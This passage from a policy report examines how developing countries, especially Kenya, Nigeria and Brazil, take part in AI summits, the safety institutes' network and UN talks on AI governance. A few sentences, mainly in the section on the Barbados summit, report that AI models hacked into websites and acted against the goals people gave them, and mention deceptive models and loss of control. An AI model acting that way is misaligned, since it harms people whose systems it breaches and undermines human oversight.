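Nalwoga, writing for CIPESA, an African digital policy organisation, found that the summit had "exposed a stark representation gap". Only two African heads of state came, from Mauritius and Seychelles, and she counted ministers from only Rwanda, Kenya, Egypt and Togo. She also counted 11 African endorsements, while the official list now has 12. She concluded that the organisers had consulted Africans too little or that the agenda did not match their priorities.

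The endorsement figures partly support Nalwoga. Of Africa's 54 states, 12 endorsed the declaration (22%), against 78 of the 139 UN members elsewhere (56%). That was still four times as many African countries as at Bletchley, and the 12 have about 475 million people, roughly a third of the continent's population, compared with a fifth for the African signatories in 2023. Rwanda also co-chaired the working group on human capital, a role no African government had at Bletchley. Nalwoga's explanations are guesses, and she mentions other causes, including tight travel budgets and weak coordination within African countries. Togo sent a minister but did not endorse the text, so attendance alone does not account for the gap.

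The second complaint was about the influence of companies. Alanoca and Okolo credit India with holding the first summit that was not invitation-only, and the organisers recorded 600,000 participants. But they argue that industry set much of the tone. Heads of the big technology firms attended on the fourth day, when the organisers kept civil society out of the main discussions. Speakers criticised this at the summit's only all-women panel, which was held in a distant room during the last session of the last day. The dates also clashed with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, which kept some people away.

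Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) give a more mixed account in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*. India set up working groups and expert groups before its summit and put civil society sessions on the official programme. A side event the researchers held drew over 400 people. They object that none of this fed into the decisions. Civil society groups could speak, but they could not help write the agenda or the declaration, and governments had no procedure for using what they heard. The summit series also has no secretariat, and nobody checks between summits whether governments have kept their promises.

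All these critics work for organisations that want a bigger role in the talks, so they have an interest in complaining. The difference they describe between attending a summit and influencing its text is still real. But their evidence is mainly about activists and academics. It doesn't show that companies crowded out the governments of developing countries, and the Indian government chose the format.

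### The institutes' network

Two technical bodies grew out of the summits, and their membership changed far less than the guest lists did. The first is the network of AI safety institutes, which the United States launched at the Seoul summit and which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only developing country among them. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) notes that Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul statement of intent that led to the network but were not among its first members. Kenya joined without having signed it. India, Brazil and Nigeria are not members.

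The network's members wanted the benefits of AI to reach countries "at all stages of development" and planned to share the most relevant research results "as appropriate", according to their mission statement, published by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada as *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. Membership gives Kenya a place among the people who design the tests, but no right to see a particular company's model. Philip Thigo, representing Kenya in San Francisco, argued that the network would help avoid fragmented governance, according to KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*.

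In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) treats the change as part of a wider trend, while the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations* attributes it to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The network still works on testing advanced AI. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that the members met in Seoul and completed their first joint guidance, on how outside evaluators should choose tests, get the best performance out of a model and make results comparable.

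Alongside the guidance, the institutes of Singapore, Canada and France each published a paper on an open question. None of the papers came from Kenya. The Canadian institute argued for being as open as possible about test methods while withholding details on weapons and cyberattacks. If other institutes follow that rule, governments outside the network will learn how the tests work but not all of the results.

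### The expert panel

The second body is the panel that advises the writers of the International AI Safety Report. Its membership still follows the Bletchley guest list, so eleven low- and middle-income countries have seats: Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Türkiye and Ukraine. The UN, the EU and the OECD also have seats. By July 2025 Brazil had nominated a professor at the University of São Paulo, Kenya an official from its technology ministry, and Nigeria an adviser to its technology minister. The Philippines had not yet nominated anyone. The United States had a nominee in July 2025 but is not on the panel listed in the report's 2026 edition.

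This gives Kenya and Nigeria a regular chance to comment on the most thorough survey of frontier risk available, a chance few other African governments have. But Bengio and colleagues describe the panel's contribution as technical feedback only and give the writers full discretion over the content. Only one of the chair and writers they name works at an institution based in a developing country, Concordia AI in Beijing. The outside reviewers were a little more varied and included the African Centre for Technology Studies in Nairobi and Digital Umuganda, a Rwandan language-technology company.

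The report's scope narrowed as the summits' agenda grew. The 2026 edition dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact to concentrate on the risks of frontier AI, leaving the wider subjects to others, including the UN's Scientific Panel. But in a foreword, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, linked AI safety in the Global South to inclusion, institutional readiness and fair access to computing power.

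### Did the longer guest list push out frontier risk?

Some people who follow the summits argue that inviting more governments that build no frontier models leaves less attention for extreme risks, because those governments care more about skills, chips and public services. CSIS reported an early version of this worry before most of the new countries joined. Critics said that adding innovation and inclusivity to the agenda in Seoul had diluted what made Bletchley unusual, and the CSIS analysts thought the criticism had some merit.

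At first sight, the summit texts addressed risk less as more countries joined. In 2023, 28 countries agreed that frontier AI poses particular risks, including misuse and loss of control. On risk, the 58 countries in 2025 addressed only information integrity. In 2026, 90 countries did not mention risk.

The order of events fits less well with the idea that wider participation displaced frontier risks. The share of developing countries among the signatories barely changed between Bletchley and Paris, whether or not China, Türkiye and Ukraine are counted as developing, yet frontier risks had already dropped off the agenda. Rich host countries had made that choice early. French officials told CSIS in 2024 that safety would be only one of five topics in Paris. In Seoul, seven developing countries signed a text that was more specific about biological weapons and deceptive models than the Bletchley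 Declaration and also had a section on inclusivity, so a summit can evidently address both frontier risks and inclusion.

The number and variety of governments that had to agree may better explain the New Delhi outcome. The United States had refused to sign the Paris statement, and India wanted it to sign this time, along with China, Russia and Iran. A text they could all accept was unlikely to contain thresholds or obligations. This is the lowest-common-denominator problem that de Mooij sees at the UN, and it would also arise among 90 rich countries. There have been only four summits, each with a different host, so nobody can separate these causes with much confidence.

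It is also doubtful that development replaced frontier risk as the summits' focus. The New Delhi signatories left out human rights, which the Seoul and Paris signatories had affirmed, and promised poor countries less than the founders of the Paris platform had. Alanoca and Okolo see a shift, beginning in Paris, towards innovation and promoting national AI champions. On that reading, more developing countries were invited at about the time the hosts lost interest in binding commitments.

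### Geneva, June 2027

Switzerland will host the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", it has set two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity "for all", and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. The official language therefore includes "safe" again, though the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) does not mention frontier AI. Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, will shape the programme as the Swiss government's delegate. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) estimates that the main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs and rules out any influence by sponsors on the agenda or the political outcome.

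Before the summit, a series of events called Road to Geneva will include consultations open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society. The summit will also run alongside a symposium on participatory AI and the AI for Good conference of the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Geneva AI Summit 2027*. That might save some delegations a second trip. But AI for Good has its own critics. Alanoca and Okolo report that technology companies supplied almost half of its speakers in 2025.

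Alanoca and Okolo, like Hickok and colleagues, expect that fewer people from poor countries may come to the 2027 summit in Geneva than came to New Delhi, because of visas and the city's high prices. Alanoca and Okolo want the organisers to support those who need it most. In its August 2026 announcements the Swiss government did not say how it would choose which governments to invite, or whether it would pay for anyone's travel. The role of the United Arab Emirates is also unsettled. Hickok and colleagues wrote in April that the Emirates had announced it would co-host in 2027 and host in 2028, but that this was unconfirmed. In New Delhi the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, spoke only of collaborating with the Emirates as the 2028 host, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). If that plan holds, the two summits after India's will both be in high-income countries.

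## What place do developing countries have in the United Nations talks?

In September 2024 the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts advising Secretary-General António Guterres, reported in *Governing AI for Humanity* that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, were party to none of seven prominent initiatives on AI governance. The body recommended a forum that every member state could join. The UN began its own talks on AI after this report.

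### How the advisers reached 118

The advisers chose seven initiatives from outside the UN. Four were texts by groups of mostly large or rich economies: the AI principles of the OECD and of the G20, a declaration by ministers of the Global Partnership on AI, and a statement by G7 ministers. The others were the Bletchley Declaration, the ministers' text from Seoul, and the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention. A country counted as a party if its government had endorsed the text, but membership of the European Union or the African Union was not enough.

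On this basis 75 countries were party to at least one initiative. The other 118 were spread very unevenly across the UN's regional groups.

| UN regional group | Members | Party to none of the seven | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 48 | 89% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 | 81% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 | 0% |
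| All | 193 | 118 | 61% |

The total depends on which initiatives the advisers sampled. One of the seven was the G7's own statement, so only G7 members could have been party to all of them, and all seven members were. The advisers also left out what the UN had already produced, including UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which all of its member states adopted. The World Economic Forum's *The UN has moved to close the gap in AI governance* (2025) overstated the finding when it described 118 countries as outside any "significant" initiative. Most developing countries had agreed to something on AI, but they had no part in the talks that richer countries started.

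The count is also out of date. Only 6 African and 8 Latin American and Caribbean countries were party to any of the seven. In February 2026, 12 African and 13 Latin American and Caribbean countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, so at least 11 countries from the two regions would no longer be counted as party to none.

### The Global Digital Compact and Resolution 79/325

Also in September 2024, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital policy within the wider Pact for the Future. It committed them to a scientific panel on AI and a dialogue among governments, both of which the advisers had proposed. In *Great Power, Greater Responsibility*, a speech published by UNSDG, Guterres called the compact the first universal agreement on governing AI. Developing countries helped negotiate the compact, but it gave them no money.

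The General Assembly created the two promised institutions on 26 August 2025, when it adopted Resolution 79/325 by consensus. The resolution lists seven themes for the Global Dialogue, including safe and trustworthy AI, capacity building, human rights and open-source models. The advisers had wanted two meetings a year, but the Assembly agreed to only one.

The Scientific Panel has a three-year remit, but the Assembly has so far mandated only one more session of the Dialogue, as participants noted at a meeting summarised in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). UN officials describe the Dialogue as a recurring annual event, but the Assembly would have to extend it.

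### The Scientific Panel

The UN chose the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates after an open call, according to IT-Online. Guterres explained in *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence* that he then put the list to the General Assembly. Members serve in a personal capacity, so a Kenyan scientist can sit on the panel, but not as the Kenyan government's nominee. By contrast, Kenya, Nigeria and Brazil each nominate someone to the expert panel behind the International AI Safety Report.

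Guterres says the members come from every region, and Tanner and colleagues add that the selection covered 140 countries and all five UN regional groups. Neither description shows how many members come from Africa, Latin America or the Middle East. The Middle East has no regional group of its own at the UN, so a fair balance among the five groups would not guarantee it a seat. Two members with clear links to developing countries are Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, and Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria in South Africa. Ressa co-chairs the panel with Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who also chairs the International AI Safety Report.

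The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Its members found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, which leaves about 10% for everyone else. They estimated that the length of software task an AI agent can complete doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. They also concluded that the AI divide is about who can influence the technology's development as well as who can use it. The co-chairs chose not to make policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. Developing countries can therefore cite the report as evidence of how concentrated computing power is, but not in support of a particular policy.

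On 22 November, the day before the Bridgetown summit, the panel released a shorter brief on capacity building. It stresses the value of countries testing AI systems in their own languages to find where the systems fail or are unsafe. Models perform far worse in many languages, from African languages to Caribbean creoles, according to Marivate, though more than 1,000 of these languages already have the foundations needed to catch up. The brief is probably the panel's most directly useful work so far for a regulator in Nairobi or Lagos, who could run such tests without owning a frontier model if the developer offers access.

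### Geneva, July 2026

The first full session of the Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, including six heads of state or government and more than 60 ministers, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Dialogue. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives a higher but less precise figure of more than 170 countries. Guterres told the opening session that 193 nations were taking part, but that was the number invited.

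A lack of travel money may explain some of the 30 or so absences. The UN used voluntary contributions to help selected participants from developing countries attend. It names four contributors: the ASEAN Foundation, two German political foundations and the Slovak foreign ministry, which is the only government contributor of the four.

Governments did not negotiate in Geneva. The organisers held no more than two thematic discussions at once so that small delegations could follow them, and a member state and a non-government representative co-chaired each theme. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, who chaired the whole event, then wrote a summary of four points on which they saw views converging:

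- AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries build capacity and do not just gain access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so sustained investment is essential.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

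The first two points closely match what governments ranked highest in the consultations, so developing countries influenced the summary. But the UN describes the summary as the co-chairs' own observations, and no government formally agreed to it or is bound by it. The four points also omit frontier models, although Guterres asked for "common baselines for frontier systems" in his opening speech, *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*.

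UN officials defend the format by saying that formal negotiation would make it harder for every country to take part on an equal footing. That is plausible, since a delegation of two cannot keep up with line-by-line bargaining in several rooms. But without formal negotiation, small states have nothing to bargain over. Among the participants whose views Tanner and colleagues summarised, several thought Geneva was the first real opportunity for governments of the Global South to shape the direction of AI governance, while others found the discussion abstract.

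Some African leaders talked about infrastructure. Mohamed al-Menfi, the head of Libya's Presidential Council, told delegates that Africa has fewer than 2% of the world's data centres and called for African states to have more say in designing the rules. Cyprus Mail's *UN’s Guterres warns AI outpacing oversight, urges global rules to protect children* (2026), a Reuters report, compared this with Africa's share of the world's population, which it put at a tenth. The share is about 18%, so the gap is wider than the report implied.

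### What were the 111 countries?

At the Bridgetown summit in November, Guterres said that 111 of the countries in Geneva had never before taken part in any discussion on AI. UN News paraphrased the remark without listing the countries or explaining how they were counted. allAfrica (2026) republished the UN News report, and the Berliner Zeitung repeated the claim.

Taken literally, the claim is wrong, because governments from more than 100 countries had attended the New Delhi summit five months before Geneva. If 163 of the UN's 193 members came to Geneva, 30 did not, so at least 70 governments must have been at both meetings and at most 93 could have been newcomers.

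Guterres may have been thinking of the advisers' figure of 118 countries. He is unlikely to have meant that 111 of them came to Geneva, because then only 52 of the other 75 countries would have come, and nearly a third of the countries already involved in the G20, the OECD or the summits would have been absent. He may have misremembered the number, or used a tally that the UN has not explained.

At least 88 of the 118 countries on the advisers' list took part in Geneva, since 30 countries were absent in total, and those 88 made up more than half of the delegations. This turnout is the UN's strongest achievement so far for a forum that cannot make rules.

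### A challenge from the Global South's civil society

Three days before the Dialogue opened, two coalitions of campaign groups, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, set out a much more radical agenda. Their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* describes the present course of AI as neocolonial. They argue that a handful of American and Chinese companies control over 90% of the world's AI data centre capacity, while communities in the South supply the minerals, land, water and badly paid labour. They think the many summits have failed to deal with this.

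They asked governments to commit to five things: an end to "AI extractivism", action against corporate impunity, fairer rules on data, investment in public computing power worldwide, and the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities. The last comes from climate negotiations, where it means that all countries share a duty but those with more wealth and more responsibility for the problem should do more. Applied to AI, it could give poor countries grounds to claim money and technology as something owed to them.

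The co-chairs' four points include investment in capacity, which overlaps with the demand for public compute, but nothing on extraction or company liability. The Dialogue ended without a negotiated text, so it is unclear from these points whether governments rejected those two demands or never seriously discussed them.

### Why a safety summit in Barbados?

In September 2026, reporters asked Guterres whether that month's gathering of world leaders in New York should include a summit on AI. He said there was no time to prepare one properly, but that a serious summit made sense "at the right moment", according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026). The summit was held on 23 November in Bridgetown, Barbados.

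Amandeep Singh Gill, Guterres's technology envoy, told the podcast host Mark Leon Goldberg that AI models had hacked into websites and acted against the goals people had given them, and that 135 countries had raised AI in their speeches to the General Assembly. He said the organisers chose Barbados because its government has long argued that the countries most exposed to global problems should help to shape the response. Prime Minister Mia Mottley had already made that case on climate change. Gill also wanted a broader idea of safety. He said risks from a few American and Chinese laboratories are important, but a system can cause harm wherever people deploy it without safeguards or an understanding of local conditions.

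Mottley connected safety with inclusion more directly. She told the summit that a country that cannot understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its own people, according to *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*, a report by 谭 (2026) for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. On this view, capacity building is a safety measure, so governments do not have to choose between the two, though most governments and most other groups ranked different ones first in the UN's consultations.

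### Who came to Bridgetown, and what they agreed

More than 250 people took part, some of them online, from governments, companies, AI safety institutes, universities and campaign groups. The UN had announced that ministers from Norway and Finland, a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts would take part. Macron and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, spoke by video. One roundtable dealt with managing risk and the other with access, inclusion and languages. Military AI was not on the agenda, though Guterres repeated his call for a ban on autonomous weapons.

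Mottley made the boldest proposals. She agreed that a frontier company should have to pay when its AI agent breaks into a Barbadian bank, and that her government should be able to shut off the company's models in an emergency. She wanted this "kill switch" to be a condition of sale. Macron similarly argued that companies should have to accept the principles of his Paris Call before entering a market. Both ideas would use a country's position as a customer. Even a small state is a customer, although a company could decline to sell to a market as small as Barbados.

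Neither idea appears in accounts of the summit's closing text, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which the hosts issued without negotiating it among governments. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the text urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that Mottley said participants had also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, and that the Finnish minister, Lulu Ranne, linked this initiative to her country's Call for Control.

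The other main request was for a multilateral AI risk management framework. Guterres wants it to include:

- shared safety measures and common approaches to testing
- clear safeguards, standards and basic transparency requirements
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models
- support so that every country can put these into practice.

Gill added that governments could share information about serious incidents and near misses, use the same terms, and insure against the remaining risks. Under his model, each country adapts a common reference to its own system. A regulator with a small staff would save a lot of work if it could adopt tests and definitions that others had already agreed on, and it would learn about accidents abroad before similar ones happened at home.

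The framework's weak point is oversight. Independent evaluators need access to the models, but because the framework would not be binding, a company or its home government could refuse. Guterres asked member states to draw it up within a year, according to AFP quotes in Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. He leaves office at the end of December 2026 and says he will urge his successor to pay particular attention to the control of AI.

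### The fund, the centres and the shared chips

In February, before the Dialogue met, Guterres proposed a global fund in New Delhi to give developing countries skills, data, affordable computing power and the institutions to use them. He set a target of $3 billion, which he said was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, according to the United Nations text of his speech. He later estimated that private investment in AI infrastructure came close to $500 billion in 2025, so the fund would equal about 0.6% of that year's spending. In Bridgetown the hosts again aimed for initial pledges of around $3 billion, but they named no donors, as the Berliner Zeitung noted.

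The capacity-building network has got further. In July Guterres said that more than 20 member states had nominated centres to it, and by the Bridgetown summit it had 27 centres of excellence in five regions, according to WAM (2026). Radio Generation's *UN chief warns AI development is outpacing safety regulations*, a Kenyan report, credits the network with establishing them. That is probably misleading, because states nominated centres and Guterres described the network as building on existing initiatives. Connecting the centres could still help them share courses and expertise.

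Participants in Bridgetown also proposed that governments, companies and philanthropists give every country a basic level of computing power through regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI. In 2024 the UN's advisers found that none of the 100 largest computing clusters able to train big AI models was in a developing country. The advisers thought it unrealistic to promise poor countries computing power that even rich ones struggle to buy, and proposed a minimum level instead. A regional pool would fit that aim. It might let Kenyan researchers test a model in Swahili or adapt an open one, but not train one that rivals the most advanced models.

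None of these measures obliges a government to do anything. The table shows where each measure stood in early December 2026.

| Measure | Stage | Money for developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Global Digital Compact | Adopted in 2024, up for review from late 2027 | None |
| Scientific Panel | At work, with a three-year remit | None |
| Global Dialogue | One session held, one more mandated | Some travel support from four contributors |
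| Bridgetown Call to Action | Issued by the hosts | An appeal, with no firm pledges |
| Risk management framework | Proposal, requested within a year | Support promised in principle |
| Capacity fund | Proposal | $3 billion sought, no donors named |
| Centres of excellence | 27 in the network | Voluntary contributions |
| Regional chip pools | Proposal | None yet |

### Washington and Beijing

The United States has taken part in the UN talks but given them little support. In September 2025, as the two new bodies began, the Trump administration rejected calls for a legally binding global body to oversee AI and preferred voluntary frameworks (Fast Company, 2025). It sent Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, to Geneva, where she spoke about AI adoption and economic growth. In September 2026 President Trump called warnings that AI might destroy humanity "a HOAX", though American companies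 accepted a voluntary safety code that month.

China has been warmer in public. Guterres spoke at its World AI Conference in Shanghai ten days after the Geneva session, and Xi Jinping met him and other leaders there. But China is also building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which will probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to set it up. The United States has an alternative in Pax Silica, its chip supply alliance. El Salvador joined in late June, less than two weeks before its ambassador opened the Geneva Dialogue as co-chair. Developing countries with few diplomats may find the offers from Washington and Beijing more attractive than a UN forum that has little to give.

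Neither power is known to have made any commitment in Bridgetown. Gill and Renata Dwan acknowledged in an article cited by the Berliner Zeitung that both countries had stayed out of earlier central safety initiatives. The two have meanwhile set up an AI hotline between themselves that includes no developing country.

### The next meetings

The second Global Dialogue is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, alongside the UN's annual forum on science and technology for development, and will draw on the Scientific Panel's next annual report. Its co-chairs will be the ambassadors of South Korea and of Saint Kitts and Nevis, a Caribbean state that the World Bank classes as high-income, so neither represents a developing country as defined here. The Swiss summit follows in June, and Gill hopes that governments will also act on the Bridgetown ideas at the G20 summit in Manchester in December 2027.

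Member states will review the Global Digital Compact during the General Assembly session that begins in September 2027. By then the Dialogue will have held both of its mandated sessions, and governments will have to decide whether to hold a third.

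## How have Kenya, Nigeria and Brazil taken part?

Kenya, Nigeria and Brazil all agreed to the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, and each has a seat on the expert panel behind the International AI Safety Report. Kenya has signed at every AI summit and joined the network of AI safety institutes. Nigeria signed the first three summit texts but not the fourth. Brazil missed the second summit and has focused more on the G20, BRICS and the United Nations.

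### Kenya's technology envoy

Kenya's AI diplomacy depends heavily on one official, Philip Thigo, the Special Envoy on Technology. He was a member of the UN's advisory body on AI and represented Kenya at the first meeting of the institutes' network. In 2026 he opened talks with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. The ICT ministry handles domestic policy, and the foreign ministry signs agreements.

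Sending the same person to most of the meetings helps a government with few AI specialists, but Kenya could lose much of its standing in these talks if he left.

### The Middle Powers Coalition

On 21 September 2026, Kenya's President William Ruto and Finland's President Alexander Stubb co-chaired a meeting in New York on AI and "middle powers", countries with some global influence but much less than the United States or China. According to KBC's *Kenya, Finland deepen AI cooperation ahead of UNGA 81* (2026), the idea came out of the Kultaranta Talks, a foreign policy gathering in Finland. The two governments were also discussing work with Nokia and the satellite company ICEYE, so Finland also had a commercial interest in the relationship.

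According to KBC, Ruto argued that no country can secure every critical mineral, make every advanced chip, build every data centre, train every frontier model and set every standard. He said a state that relies on others for all of this has "sovereignty in law but dependency in practice", because it keeps its legal authority but has few real choices. He therefore wanted countries to pool capabilities where scale is indispensable and keep national control where accountability is essential. He called this "shared sovereignty" and denied that it meant giving up sovereignty.

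He then applied the argument to Africa, which he said cannot supply the minerals, energy, data and talent for AI and then import the finished product at a premium. He also wanted the United Nations to remain central, because the people affected by AI should have a say in its rules.

The division between shared and national powers is sensible up to a point. Kenya and its partners could buy chips together, for example, while Kenyan regulators decided how hospitals in Nairobi use the resulting system. But partners may disagree about something they have pooled. If the chips were in Finland, Finnish and EU law would apply to them, and the US government could restrict the supply of new ones. Kenya would then have a share of the computing power but could not guarantee its own access to it. Ruto's remarks in New York did not address this problem.

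Stubb's reasoning was similar. He said that countries needed a stake in AI's development and mentioned electricity as one critical input. He proposed handling AI through companies, governments and regional rules while building a global system through the UN. KBC called the gathering a meeting of the "Middle Powers Coalition" but did not mention a list of members, a budget or a secretariat, so the evidence so far points more to a meeting than to an organisation.

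That day, Ruto also signed a leaders' call for independent testing and stronger international oversight of frontier models, according to Radio Generation's *Kenya joins 20 nations in demanding stronger AI safeguards* (2026).

### The plan for an African AI safety initiative

Four days earlier, Capital FM Kenya's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026) reported that Kenya was working with other countries on a declaration about AI safety. Thigo said the subject had gained momentum after Ruto and President Emmanuel Macron of France held a session on it at the France-Africa summit in Nairobi. The initiative focuses particularly on protecting children.

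It is hard to say how African this initiative is. Capital FM Kenya named Australia and the United Kingdom as partners, but no other African government. The text was still being prepared in September. Child safety is quite different from the frontier risks that ministers discussed in Seoul, though other governments may agree on it more easily, as the Geneva Dialogue suggested. If Kenya persuades its neighbours to sign, African governments would have a common text on safety that they had drafted at least partly themselves.

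### The joint declaration with Anthropic

On 22 September, the day after the Middle Powers meeting, Kenya and Anthropic signed a joint declaration in New York. Korir Sing'oei, Kenya's principal secretary for foreign affairs, and Elizabeth Kelly, who heads Anthropic's work on beneficial uses of AI, signed it. Pulse Kenya's *Kenya signs AI deal with Anthropic as Ruto leads UN delegation* (2026) dates the talks from June, when Thigo first spoke to Kelly. He later travelled to Silicon Valley to meet Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. On 3 September an Anthropic delegation discussed training for civil servants, small businesses, cybersecurity and pilot projects with John Tanui, the principal secretary for ICT.

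The declaration covers:

- AI skills and capacity building
- research
- responsible uses in the public sector
- AI safety and evaluation
- uses in education and health.

The two sides plan to move on to pilots, research projects and training with Kenyan institutions. The Office of the Prime Cabinet Secretary and the foreign ministry, not the ICT ministry, will coordinate the work.

Kenyan law, including its rules on data protection, cybersecurity and the public sector, will govern any later programme that involves access. Kenya also keeps authority over its public data, and government institutions must still protect personal and sensitive information. These safeguards matter if a ministry puts health records or school results through a foreign company's model. They do not cover Anthropic's decisions in California, such as how to train a model or when to release it.

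The parts of the declaration on safety and evaluation are the most closely related to the frontier talks. In Radio Generation's *Kenya, Anthropic deepen responsible AI collaboration* (2026), Thigo said that the partnership would strengthen Kenya's capacity to help evaluate and govern AI. That suggests the capacity is still limited, two years after Kenya joined the institutes' network.

In August 2024 Anthropic agreed to give the American AI safety institute, which Kelly then directed, access to its major new models before and after release, but no report of the Kenyan declaration describes a similar right. Whitehead (2026), in *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic*, noted that the parties had announced no funding, computing power or timetable, and that Anthropic had mentioned Kenya in a report on misuse of its models days before.

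Kenya still gained a direct channel to a frontier developer, which few developing countries have. Whether this leads to more than training courses depends on what Kenya and the developer write into the first programmes.

### Nigeria's signatures

Nigeria's technology ministry leads on AI. Bosun Tijani, the minister of communications and digital economy, represented the country at Bletchley, according to Nairametrics' *Nigeria, 27 other countries sign ‘Bletchley Declaration’ on AI safety*. Kenya, by contrast, gave its foreign ministry the coordinating role on Anthropic.

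Nigeria signed the Seoul ministerial statement in May 2024, apparently without attending. It also signed the Paris statement in February 2025 and joined other governments there in backing Current AI, a fund for public interest projects. In February 2026 it did not endorse the New Delhi declaration.

The reason for that gap is unclear. Most African governments did not endorse the text either, nor did the African Union Commission, which had signed in Paris. The declaration was undemanding, so an objection to its content seems unlikely. Weak coordination or a missed deadline would explain the absence at least as well.

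### Nigeria in the African Union and BRICS

The African Union's main position on AI is the Continental AI Strategy, which its Executive Council of ministers endorsed in July 2024. Nigeria had the means to influence the text because it has a seat on that council and is one of the union's largest contributors. The strategy does not attribute its proposals to particular governments, so readers can tell from it that Nigeria went along with the African position, but not how far Nigeria shaped it.

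Nigeria is also a partner country of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, China, India, Russia and South Africa. BRICS leaders welcomed it as one of ten partners in their Rio summit declaration of July 2025 (BRICS, 2025). Partners can take part in summits, but only the 11 full members adopt the declarations. Partnership brings Nigeria closer than Kenya to Brazil's efforts on AI.

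### Can Nigeria test models?

Nigeria does not appear to have a public body that can test frontier models for dangerous abilities. It is not a member of the international network of AI safety institutes, to which such a body would probably belong, though a country could have capable testers without being a member.

Nigeria's nearest candidate for testing frontier models is the National Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics in Abuja, a research and development centre within the government's IT agency. It worked with the Lagos company Awarri on an open model for Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Nigerian-accented English, which the ministry presented in September 2025. People who have built such a model could plausibly check how well a foreign one handles the same languages and whether its safeguards still work in them, a kind of test the UN's Scientific Panel recommended in November 2026.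 Testing whether a model helps someone make a pathogen takes specialists in biology, secure facilities and cooperation from the developer, and there is no sign that the centre has them.

### Brazil and the G20

Brazil chaired the G20 in 2024, which let it set the agenda for a group that includes the United States, China and the European Union. Its presidency was the first to begin with the African Union as a full member. Digital ministers met in Maceió in September and leaders in Rio de Janeiro in November. In their declaration, the leaders treated AI mainly as a means of inclusive development and supported capacity building for poorer countries. They recognised the United Nations' role in international cooperation on AI alongside that of other forums, which left room for the AI summits and the G7, where the G20's rich members have more weight.

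President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva had been blunter at the General Assembly that September, when he asked for intergovernmental governance of AI with a seat for every state. His foreign minister, Mauro Vieira, made a similar case in Paris five months later. Brazil has thus consistently preferred universal forums, but it has still attended the AI summits.

### The BRICS statement and its follow-up

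Brazil hosted the BRICS summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, where leaders adopted a separate Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence. They said the UN should be at the core of AI governance, defended each state's right to regulate AI under its own laws, and called for developing countries to have access to the technology and help in using it. Brazil made more progress in BRICS than it had in the G20, where the United States and its allies also took part.

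The follow-up has consisted mostly of renewed commitments. That September, BRICS ministers reaffirmed that they would carry out the summit's decisions, including the statement. At the next summit, in New Delhi on 12 September 2026, the leaders again committed to implementing it. Hindustan Times' *Brics leaders vow crackdown on ‘scam compounds’* described this as the central AI commitment in a declaration that all 11 members adopted.

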